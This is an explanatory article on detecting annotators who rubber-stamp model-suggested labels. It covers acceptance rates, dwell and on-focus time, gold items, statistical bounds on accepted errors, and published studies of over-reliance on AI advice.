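# Detecting rubber-stamping of machine suggestions from acceptance rates and time logs

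## What rubber-stamping is and what the logs record

Data annotation means attaching labels, ratings or other judgments to text, images or video, usually to train or test a machine-learning model. Many projects now run a model over the material first and ask people to review its output, a practice called pre-annotation. A *suggestion* is a label, rating or action that a machine proposes to a person, who can accept, change or reject it. *Rubber-stamping* means accepting suggestions without checking them, so acceptance does not depend on whether they are right. The model's errors then enter the data as human judgments. Project managers seldom watch annotators at work, so they look for rubber-stamping in the annotation software's log.

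### One annotator, five log rows

Suppose an annotator sorts customer messages for an electricity supplier. The screen shows a message, a category suggested by a model, a button to accept that category, and a list of other categories. The log rows below are invented.

| Item | Suggestion | Decision | Time shown | Time submitted | Window focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | billing | accepted | 10:02:11 | 10:02:24 | throughout |
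| 102 | outage | changed to billing | 10:02:25 | 10:02:51 | throughout |
| 103 | moving house | accepted | 10:02:52 | 10:02:54 | throughout |
| 104 | billing | accepted | 10:02:55 | 10:02:57 | throughout |
| 105 | outage | accepted | 10:02:58 | 10:07:40 | away 10:03:02 to 10:07:36 |

*Dwell time* is the time between an item's appearance and the annotator's decision on it. It was 13 seconds for item 101 and two seconds for item 103. Item 105 has the longest dwell time of the five, 282 seconds, but the annotator was in another window for 274 of them. That leaves eight seconds of *on-focus time*, the part of dwell time when the task window was active. Item 104 is a *gold item*, one with a known answer that the project mixed into the work to measure accuracy. The right category was "outage", but the annotator accepted "billing".

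Such a log can show three signs of rubber-stamping. An annotator's *acceptance rate*, the share of all suggestions they accept unchanged, may be higher than the *suggestion accuracy*, the share of suggestions that are correct. Their dwell time may be too short for anyone to have read the item. They may also fail gold items. Five rows prove nothing about an annotator, but over several hundred, any of the three signs might justify a *flag*, which marks an annotator or a batch for closer review.

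Real review screens differ mainly in how much work it takes to reject a suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed crowd workers an emissions table from a company report and a figure "according to the AI", then asked whether the figure was correct. Some of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they answered no. For *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a benchmark on judging personality from video, 24 annotators reviewed 45,609 behavioral cues that a model had drafted. They kept 78.2 percent, corrected 14.6 percent and deleted 5.9 percent. The tool stored the model's draft beside the annotator's version. An audit needs at least both versions, because nobody can compute an acceptance rate once the software has overwritten the suggestion.

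Logs vary more in how they record time. *PhyGround* (2026), where annotators rated the physics of generated videos without any machine suggestion, logged the seconds from page load to submission and the number of times the annotator pressed play. The play count can show that someone left the page open for a minute and rated a video without watching it, which the time alone would miss, but it sometimes failed to register. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) recorded clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and changes of window focus, with timestamps to the millisecond. The focus changes make it possible to compute on-focus time.

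The order of items within a session is also worth keeping. In *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, annotators swiped to accept or reject cards of three sentences each, at a median of 27.5 seconds a card. All six annotators who reviewed 40 or more cards rejected fewer items after the 20th card than before it. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain the drop.

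### Right or wrong, accepted or not

To say how well an annotator reviewed, one has to cross the decision with the truth. Here is a larger invented batch from the same annotator:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 152 | 22 | 174 |
| Changed or rejected | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The suggestion accuracy, written *p*, is 160/200, or 0.80. Four rates describe the annotator:

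- The acceptance rate *a* is 174/200 = 0.87.
- The *right-acceptance rate* *s*, the share of correct suggestions that the annotator accepts, is 152/160 = 0.95.
- The *wrong-acceptance rate* *u*, the share of incorrect suggestions that the annotator accepts, is 22/40 = 0.55. Beck and colleagues call this undercorrection.
- *Overcorrection*, changing or rejecting a suggestion that was correct, has a rate of 8/160 = 0.05, which is 1 − *s*.

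An ordinary log gives only the row totals, 174 and 26. Splitting them into columns requires the correct answers, which projects outside experiments have only for their gold items, if at all. The table also doesn't show whether an annotator who changed a wrong label replaced it with the right one.

In these terms, rubber-stamping means that *s* equals *u*. Someone who accepts everything has *s* = *u* = 1. Someone who accepts blindly but changes a random tenth of the items has *s* = *u* = 0.9, and looks much more diligent in the log than they are. A careful and competent annotator has *s* near 1 and *u* near 0.

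The hypothetical annotator falls in between, and the table doesn't show why. If we ignore the few overcorrections, *u* would be 0.55 for a person who accepts 55 percent of the items without checking them and checks the rest perfectly, but also for a person who checks every item and misses 55 percent of the errors.

### Other behavior that leaves the same trace

*Perception or Prejudice* reports acceptance rates from 66.9 percent for one annotator to 91.9 percent for another. The researchers flagged work with abnormally high rates and filtered it out, which removed about 8 percent of the submitted videos. Some of that work may have been rubber-stamped, but some may have come from annotators who had better drafts or were worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

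A high acceptance rate can reflect justified trust. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, a careful reviewer accepts about 98 percent of what it proposes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on complacency, therefore ties it to two further conditions: the person monitors the system less often than some normative rate, and failures result. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, relays the objection that nobody can rigorously define the optimal rate, so a missed signal that proved important only in hindsight does not show that the operator looked too seldom. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, sets a stricter standard, under which appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect. Users who adopt everything an accurate system proposes may perform well, but by that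 standard they are merely complying.

The stricter standard is more useful for judging a dataset's quality, because an annotator may have sound reasons to stop checking, but every remaining error still goes through. The data can distinguish trust from stamping only if the annotator still treats wrong suggestions differently from right ones, so that *u* stays well below *s*. A very accurate model provides few wrong suggestions for measuring this difference, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is also more likely with highly reliable systems.

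A single acceptance is also ambiguous. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that counting acceptances lumps together people who reached the same answer themselves and people who relied on the machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's initial decision already matched the advice. Laboratory studies therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they switch to it. An ordinary review screen shows the suggestion from the start, so there is no first answer. *Blind labels*, which annotators give without seeing any suggestion, can substitute for first answers in comparisons between groups.

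People can also read an item, consider the suggestion and be persuaded by it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes from a codebook, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Annotators relied heavily on the suggestions but did not work faster with them. On the main set of excerpts, the average time was 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of the difference. The failure rate on comprehension checks was 11.6 percent overall and did not change significantly with assistance. People who rubber-stamp to save effort should finish sooner, so most of these annotators probably read the excerpts and then anchored on a plausible answer.

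People can look at the evidence and still miss an error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that would have exposed it. This effect is called "looking but not seeing". A log of clicks and scrolling would suggest that such a person had checked properly.

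Machine suggestions do not always sway annotators. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared annotators who marked anomalous events in video with and without pre-annotations, and found that the assisted ones were just as close to the group consensus. However, the consensus combined the annotations of all six people who worked on each video, so errors that assisted annotators shared could have shifted the consensus too.

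Annotators who lack the knowledge to judge a suggestion may accept a wrong one or change a correct one. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in their suggested emissions figures. Annotators caught 82 percent of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules. On one further table the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowledge of two accounting methods, and only 21 percent of annotators handled it properly.

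Lack of knowledge is the easiest look-alike to distinguish from rubber-stamping, provided the project knows which suggestions were wrong and in what way. An annotator who rubber-stamps should accept wrong suggestions at about the same rate for every kind of error, while one who lacks knowledge accepts more of them as difficulty increases. Beck and colleagues similarly take the large differences between tables as a sign that few of their annotators were speeding or giving uniform answers.

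A reviewer can make a real decision in a very short dwell time. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* builds on findings that expert radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms at better than chance after a half-second look. Untrained participants performed at chance after half a second and did no better with unlimited time. A dwell time that suggests a novice is rushing may therefore reflect a specialist's skill.

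Radiologists' quick impressions may show some skill, but they are often inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same images on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough with themselves to reach the study's minimum standard for reliability, an intraclass correlation of 0.6 (where 1 is perfect consistency), and agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31. Better-than-chance accuracy is a low standard for labels that will be used to train a model. The sensible use of such findings is to avoid removing annotators for short times alone. *PhyGround* followed this rule because a fast annotator may be a careful one.

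### What undetected stamping does to the data

A rubber-stamped label looks the same as a checked one. People who later use the dataset see a human judgment, and may see several that agree. Suppose three annotators label yes-or-no items without seeing any suggestions, and each errs independently on 10 percent of them. Their majority vote is wrong on 2.8 percent of the items. If all three instead accept without checking the suggestions of a model that errs on 10 percent, the vote is wrong on 10 percent and the annotators agree on every item.

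Agreement between annotators is a common measure of label quality, but Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate quality when everyone saw the same suggestion. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators of an excerpt applied 8 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen for it when no suggestions were shown, and 38 percent when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. The suggestions also changed the findings drawn from the labels. Annotators identified one motive for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", in 4 of 200 excerpts when they labeled blind and in 19 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

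A model scored on such labels looks better than it is. If annotators stamped every suggestion, the model would get a perfect score. In the same experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels, was 0.47 against blind labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels it had influenced. Some of the gain might reflect better labels, because blind crowd labels are a noisy standard for a subjective task. But each model gained on the labels that it had influenced, which fits a pull toward the suggestions fairly well. Persuasion probably explains most of the gain here, and stamping would also inflate the scores by moving labels toward the suggestions.

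Developers use preference data to train language models toward answers that people favor, and annotators produce these data on a similar screen. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared two responses, rated one as slightly better, better or much better, and briefly justified the choice. They were not allowed to use language-model tools. On such a screen, machine judgments can appear as a suggested rating or as a score beside each response. They can also enter before the rating step. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the guideline for judging each pair, and annotators could consult other models but were not allowed to rely on them fully.

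## What an acceptance rate can prove

The suggestion accuracy *p* and an annotator's acceptance rate *a* determine the smallest share of wrong suggestions that the annotator can have accepted.

### From acceptance rate to accepted errors

The acceptance rate combines the right-acceptance rate *s* and the wrong-acceptance rate *u*, each weighted by the share of suggestions it applies to:

*a* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*u*

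For the annotator in the 200-item table above, the acceptance rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.87. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum to split a person's total adherence to a machine's recommendations into correct and wrong adherence.

Knowing *a* and *p* leaves two unknowns, *s* and *u*, so the equation has many solutions. But *s* cannot exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible *u*:

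*u* ≥ (*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the share of suggestions that are right, is 0.90, and an annotator accepts 95 percent of all suggestions. The bound is 0.05/0.10, so the annotator accepted at least half of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The annotator accepted 950, so at least 50 of those must be wrong, even if they include all 900 right ones.

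The true figure may be much higher than the bound, because every right suggestion that the annotator rejects leaves room for another accepted error. At *p* = 0.90, each percentage point off *s* adds nine points to *u*. Two very different annotators can therefore have the same acceptance rate of 95 percent:

| | Right suggestions accepted (of 900) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 100) | *s* | *u* |
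|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every right suggestion and half the wrong ones | 900 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accepts 95 percent of everything at random | 855 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the labels are yes or no, rejecting a wrong suggestion produces the right label. The first annotator then leaves 950 correct labels, 50 more than the model had. The random accepter leaves 860, so that review made the data worse. The acceptance rate proves that both let many errors through, but it cannot show which of them was rubber-stamping.

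A low acceptance rate can also prove that an annotator rejected some right suggestions, which must have happened if *a* is below *p*. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the final labels are always less accurate than the model's own when *a* is below 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.90, that limit is 80 percent. An annotator below it has rejected more than 20 percent of the suggestions when only 10 percent were wrong, and so has introduced more errors than they corrected. People can fall below the limit even if they are fairly good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives the example of a person who accepts correct advice with probability 0.7 and incorrect advice with probability 0.3. With a 90 percent accurate model, that person would accept 66 percent of the suggestions and lower the accuracy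 of the labels to 70 percent.

### When the acceptance rate equals the accuracy

A perfect annotator accepts every correct suggestion and no others, so the acceptance rate *a* equals the model's accuracy *p*. But *a* = *p* does not prove that an annotator is perfect, because someone who accepts a random 90 percent of the suggestions from a 90 percent accurate model also has *a* = *p*, with *u* = 0.90.

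Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions, a model that gets seven of them right, and a person who follows seven of its recommendations. If the person follows the seven right ones, their final accuracy is 100 percent. If they follow all three wrong ones and only four right ones, it is 40 percent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the same example for a model that is right two times in three and a person who follows two thirds of its recommendations. Final accuracy can then range from 33.3 to 100 percent, and no other acceptance rate leaves a wider range. An acceptance rate that matches the model's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how well an annotator is judging its suggestions.

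Accepting suggestions at random in proportion to their accuracy would resemble a habit psychologists call probability matching. If one button pays out on 70 percent of trials and another on 30 percent, the best strategy is to press the first button every time. A person who matches presses it only 70 percent of the time and wins on 58 percent of trials (0.7² + 0.3²). *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, as its title indicates, disputes that people do this by default.

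Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested the idea with machine advice. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid they knew to be 93 percent reliable. The researchers compared participants' performance with seven models of how a person might combine the aid's judgment with their own. In all three experiments, participants' ability to tell the colors apart came closest to what a matching model predicts, in which the person defers to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability and otherwise uses their own judgment. But participants leaned toward the aid's answers much less than the model implies, so they probably used some other strategy that worked about as well.

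The experiments also show how attentive people can have an unremarkable acceptance rate and poor results. In the first experiment, participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the aid. They would have reached 93 percent by accepting all of the aid's judgments, so they must have rejected more correct judgments than wrong ones.

### Sampling error

So far *p* has been the accuracy of the specific suggestions the annotator reviewed. A project usually knows only the model's average accuracy, and a particular batch may contain more or fewer errors than average. A perfect annotator's acceptance rate varies with the batch's accuracy. If *p* is instead the model's average accuracy and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of that acceptance rate over *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.90, that is 3 percentage points over 100 items and 1.5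 points over 400.

These figures matter when a project sets a threshold. Suppose it flags everyone who accepts at least 95 percent of the suggestions from a 90 percent accurate model. Over 100 items, a perfect annotator reaches that level with a probability of 5.8 percent, which is the rule's *false-flag rate*, the share of careful annotators whom it wrongly flags. In a team of 200 perfect annotators, it would flag about a dozen. Over 400 items the probability falls below one in a thousand. (The share of flags that are correct depends also on how many annotators really rubber-stamp.)

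The comparison gets harder as the model improves, because *a* cannot go above 100 percent. With *p* = 0.99, an annotator who accepts everything is only one percentage point above the expected rate. A perfect annotator would also accept everything if the batch contained no errors, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ for *n* items. This probability stays above 5 percent until the batch reaches 299 items. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies.

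| Suggestion accuracy *p* | Standard deviation of a perfect annotator's *a*, 100 items | The same, 400 items | Items before accepting everything is surprising at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 14 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points | 29 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points | 2,995 |

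In every row, the last column shows the point at which the annotator should have seen about three wrong suggestions. A record of 299 acceptances is therefore no stronger evidence than those three missed errors.

The table's figures also hold only if errors are independent, and often they aren't. A model that misreads a form may get every field wrong. If items come in groups of five that are all right or all wrong together, 100 items carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard deviation at *p* = 0.90 rises from 3 to 6.7 points. A threshold set without allowing for this will flag careful people who happened to get a few clean forms.

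### Errors in the accuracy figure

The accuracy figure has its own sampling error. If an audit finds 90 of 100 suggestions right, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. For an annotator with *a* = 0.95, the bound on *u* is 71 percent at the bottom of that interval and 17 percent at the top. Only a larger audit can narrow this range, however many of the annotator's decisions are logged. The same error affects every annotator's bound, so an audit that underestimates accuracy by chance makes the whole team look careless. Comparing annotators with one another avoids this problem, but then a team in which everybody rubber-stamps looks normal.

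Auditors need to label without seeing the machine's suggestions, or their estimate of *p* will be inflated in the same way as the F1 scores above. In the extreme case, a project computes *p* from the reviewed labels themselves, so *p* equals *a* and the excess is zero however much rubber-stamping there was.

Even an accurate overall *p* may not apply to a particular annotator's queue, because many projects send people the items on which the model is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking with an AI assistant, analyzed human raters only on items where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time overall but 70 percent of the time in such a queue. An annotator there who accepts 90 percent of suggestions seems slightly strict if judged by the overall figure. With the queue's accuracy, the bound shows that they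 accepted at least two thirds of the wrong suggestions. The opposite mistake can happen with an easy queue, where the model is right 99 percent of the time. A careful annotator will accept about 99 percent of those suggestions, and using the overall figure would wrongly imply that they accepted at least four fifths of the errors.

Wrong suggestions also seem to do much of their harm in the hard queue. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items. Showing people the model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

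Model updates cause a similar problem. If a new version raises *p* from 0.90 to 0.96, a careful annotator's acceptance rate should rise with it. Anyone still using the old figure would wrongly conclude that the annotator now accepts at least 60 percent of the wrong suggestions. The remedy is to store the model version with each suggestion and audit each version separately. The material can also change, so a project needs to repeat the audit even if the model stays the same.

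### Three definitions of excessive acceptance

Researchers have not settled on what counts as accepting too much. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that no acceptance rate is agreed to be the right one, and list three conditions under which reliance may count as excessive:

- The acceptance rate is higher than the system's accuracy (*a* > *p*).
- People accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones (*u* > *s*).
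- People accept incorrect suggestions that they would have got right alone more often than they accept correct suggestions on items they would have got wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues use the comparison with accuracy. It needs only an ordinary log and an estimate of *p*, which makes it the practical choice for a project without gold items. Comparing *u* with *s* requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. The two conditions can give opposite verdicts, as these invented annotators show for *p* = 0.90:

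| Annotator | *s* | *u* | *a* | *a* > *p*? | *u* > *s*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | no |
| Accepts a random 90 percent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | no | no |
| Accepts all right suggestions and half the wrong ones | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | yes | no |
| Finds the model's errors more convincing than its right answers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.815 | no | yes |

Read literally, the condition *u* > *s* excludes rubber-stamping, where the two rates are equal. It applies only to people whom the suggestions actively mislead. That can happen when a wrong answer looks plausible and the right one looks odd. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, only readers who knew two accounting methods could judge the emissions table.

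Many experiments use a simpler rule and count every accepted error as over-reliance. Jakubik and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of instances in which people followed an incorrect recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice "detrimental adherence" and rejecting correct advice "detrimental override". These labels describe single decisions, so by this standard a careful annotator who misses one error in a thousand items has over-relied once.

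The condition based on what people would have answered alone is meant to isolate the machine's effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines four relevant outcomes. If the person's first answer was right and the advice wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance. Under this condition, reliance is excessive when people switch at a higher rate in cases where switching hurts than in cases where it helps. A person who adopts every suggestion always switches in both kinds of case, so this condition also fails to detect complete rubber-stamping.

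The choice of definition also determines whether an error the person would have made anyway counts as over-reliance, as when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the traditional view, taken by 10 of the 22 studies it reviews, counts this case as over-reliance. The view based on first answers, taken by another 10, leaves it out. Someone checking a dataset cares about the error either way, but only the traditional view attributes it to the suggestion.

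Even studies that record first answers divide by different totals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7 percent of the cases where they were initially correct, and that teams missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and defines over-reliance as how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong. If a team and its AI are both usually right, the AI could mislead the team in only a small share of the cases where the team was initially right. The 1.7 percent is therefore compatible with a much higher rate under the definition in *Adjust for Trust*.

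Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that counting accepted errors confuses two failings. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong items. Without this separation, the same team can appear to rely on its AI too little because it does worse than the AI alone, and too much because it accepts some of the AI's errors.

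In Guo and colleagues' framework, an annotator can accept every suggestion without over-relying on the model. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time, the annotator alone is right 70 percent of the time, and nothing on the screen helps the annotator tell when the model is wrong. Accepting everything then produces the most accurate labels this annotator can give, but the project was paying for a human check and the labels don't contain one.

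Ordinary review screens don't record what reviewers would answer before seeing a suggestion, and asking them would use up most of the time that suggestions are supposed to save. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to their first guess. An alternative is to use other people, working without suggestions, as the baseline. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases, counted over-reliance where assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same requirement right. By this measure, assisted reviewers relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

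### Judgments without an agreed answer

Preference ratings and other matters of taste have no agreed right answer, so there is no *p* to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect here. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) faced this problem in *Guidance Source Matters*, a study in which people chose which columns of a dataset to use in a business report. Nobody could say how many columns were right, so the researchers had to adapt existing measures of reliance into new ones.

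A project can get a baseline by hiding the model's suggestions for a random subset of items. The software stores these suggestions, and annotators label the items without seeing them. The share of blind labels that match the hidden suggestions, written *b* here, replaces *p*. It measures how often people would have agreed with the model anyway.

Suppose annotators agree with 70 percent of the hidden suggestions and accept 88 percent of the visible ones. Disagreement has fallen from 30 percent to 12 percent, so a net 60 percent of the disagreements have disappeared:

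(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = (0.88 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.60

This is the bound on *u* with *b* in place of *p*. It gives the minimum share of would-be disagreements that became acceptances. The word "net" is needed because seeing a suggestion can also lead annotators to reject a label they would have chosen blind. If annotators would have matched the model blind on 70 of 100 items but rejected 5 of those suggestions after seeing them, the 88 acceptances consist of 65 expected agreements and 23 conversions. So 23 of the 30 would-be disagreements, or 77 percent, became acceptances.

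The closest published measure is the switch rate in *Adjust for Trust*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. It tracks individual decisions, so it requires people to answer before they see the suggestion, whereas hiding suggestions gives only a group average. For numerical ratings, Narechania and colleagues describe weight of advice, which divides how far a person moved toward the advice by how far the advice was from their first rating. Someone who first gives an essay 4 points, sees a suggested 8 and settles on 7 has moved three quarters of the way.

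Both *a* and *b* have sampling errors, and the division magnifies them. With 200 hidden and 200 visible suggestions, the 95 percent interval around the 60 percent runs from about 38 to 74 percent. That is precise enough to establish that the suggestions had an effect in a group, but a reliable figure for a single annotator would require that person to label several hundred items blind. The hidden and visible items must also be equally difficult, which random assignment ensures on average. If the project hid suggestions only on items where the model was unsure, *b* would be too low and the effect would look too large.

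The result measures influence, which can occur without negligence. Many disagreements over preferences are near-ties. An annotator who finds two responses about equally good might choose either one on a blind screen, so a visible suggestion can tip the choice even when the annotator is careful. The suggestion may also help the annotator notice something they had overlooked, such as a factual error. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, suggestions strongly shifted the labels, although annotators spent no less time labeling.

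*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of following a machine against the evidence. In weak automation bias, which the paper associates with negligence, people do not consult readily available evidence that would contradict the machine. In strong automation bias, people know of the contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway. The paper describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of the pilots complied, while 25 percent made the same error with a traditional checklist. The difference shows that the automated advice had a large effect, but not how many pilots failed to look at their instruments and how many looked but trusted the checklist more.

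Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors may not count as automation bias when operators have an unreasonable workload. An annotator whose quota leaves four seconds per item may accept suggestions without reading them, but whoever set the quota is then largely at fault.

This measure can also fail to detect negligence. If an annotator would have agreed with the model on every item anyway, accepting everything unread changes none of the labels, and *a* equals *b*. The comparison gives the strongest evidence against an annotator when their acceptance rate is close to 100 percent on items where blind labelers often disagree with the model. An annotator who read those items might accept some suggestions because they were persuasive or the choice was nearly a tie, but should still reject others.

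## Experiments in which the wrong suggestions were known

Ordinary logs don't record which suggestions were wrong, but researchers can establish this by planting errors or by having a second group label the same items blind. They can then check whether speed and high acceptance rates, which any project can see in its logs, are associated with accepting wrong suggestions.

### Planted errors in emissions tables

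Beck and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. In it, 2,784 crowd workers each checked figures from ten emissions tables. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right values. Everyone started with the same three tables, where the suggestions were either all right or all wrong, then checked the other seven in random order. The results are based on those seven, of which four had a wrong suggestion and three had a right one.

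On these seven tables, 43 percent of the model's suggestions were correct, and few projects would use a model with such low accuracy. A person who accepted every suggestion would have handled 43 percent of them correctly, and a person who rejected every suggestion would have handled 57 percent correctly. The annotators handled about 67 percent correctly.

The annotators caught 82 percent of the altered digits. Anyone who accepts every suggestion accepts the altered digits too, so at most about 18 percent of the annotators can have worked that way. Yet 69 percent accepted the errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules, so at least half of all annotators accepted those errors without accepting everything. A project that planted only hard errors could therefore mistake most of its annotators for rubber-stampers.

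### Time spent and errors accepted

The annotation tool recorded the time spent on each screen, but the raw times don't help identify careless work. Neither an annotator's total time nor their time on the instructions correlated with accuracy (*r* was below 0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on screens with right ones. They also averaged 55 seconds for both correct and incorrect decisions.

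The order of the tables can account for even the one-second difference. Annotators spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. The first three tables contained a third of the right suggestions and 27 percent of the wrong ones. This alone would produce averages of about 56 seconds for right suggestions and 54 for wrong ones.

Beck and colleagues also fitted regression models that divided annotators into four equal groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions. In these models, annotators who spent longer in total were more accurate and accepted fewer errors, but they also overcorrected more. The paper tentatively attributes the overcorrection to people seeing errors that aren't there or rejecting suggestions when in doubt. It reports both the raw and the adjusted results but doesn't reconcile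 them.

The two results may be compatible. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.04 is statistically significant even though it explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation in accuracy, so the regression result may reflect a real but tiny effect. The regression also groups annotators by time, which limits the influence of extreme values. Someone who leaves a table open over lunch can distort a correlation, but in the regression they are only placed in the slowest quarter.

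The discrepancy may also arise partly because the raw correlation is with accuracy, which is lowered by both accepted errors and overcorrections. If slower annotators accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones, the two effects partly cancel. Correlating time with the wrong-acceptance rate *u* alone would show how much of the discrepancy this explains, but the paper doesn't report that correlation.

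Difficulty further obscures the relationship between time and accuracy. With the two hardest tables excluded, annotators were slightly less accurate on the tables that took them longer. A long dwell time can mean that the annotator was careful, which raises accuracy, or that the table was confusing, which lowers it. The average of 48 seconds suggests that few people rushed, so the weak correlation is little evidence about an annotator who takes two seconds per item. It is evidence against using moderate differences in speed to rank people who are all taking their time.

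### What made annotators accept more errors

Annotators who had to type in the correct value after rejecting a suggested figure rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect". They accepted more wrong suggestions, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but overcorrected less. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, though the difference disappeared in the regression.

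The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions, without making them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. An acceptance rate therefore depends partly on how the screen handles rejections. A threshold that works for a tool with a one-click reject button will flag too many people if the project moves to a tool that requires a correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting takes no extra work for the first group.

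Half of the annotators were told that the most accurate tenth would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 they earned for the task. The offer had no meaningful effect. Money might have reduced the accepted errors if laziness had caused many of them, so this result is evidence against laziness, but it is weak because the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average. The researchers also consider that annotators may already have been doing their best on a difficult task.

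Annotators who first saw three wrong suggested figures were also no better or worse at catching the later errors than those who first saw three right ones. This held when the researchers excluded people who gave the same answer on all ten tables.

Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes rejected more suggestions, accepted fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they overcorrected more. Annotators who had not taken the survey behaved like those who favored AI. Beck and colleagues regard this unsurveyed group as typical of the crowd workers a project would normally recruit.

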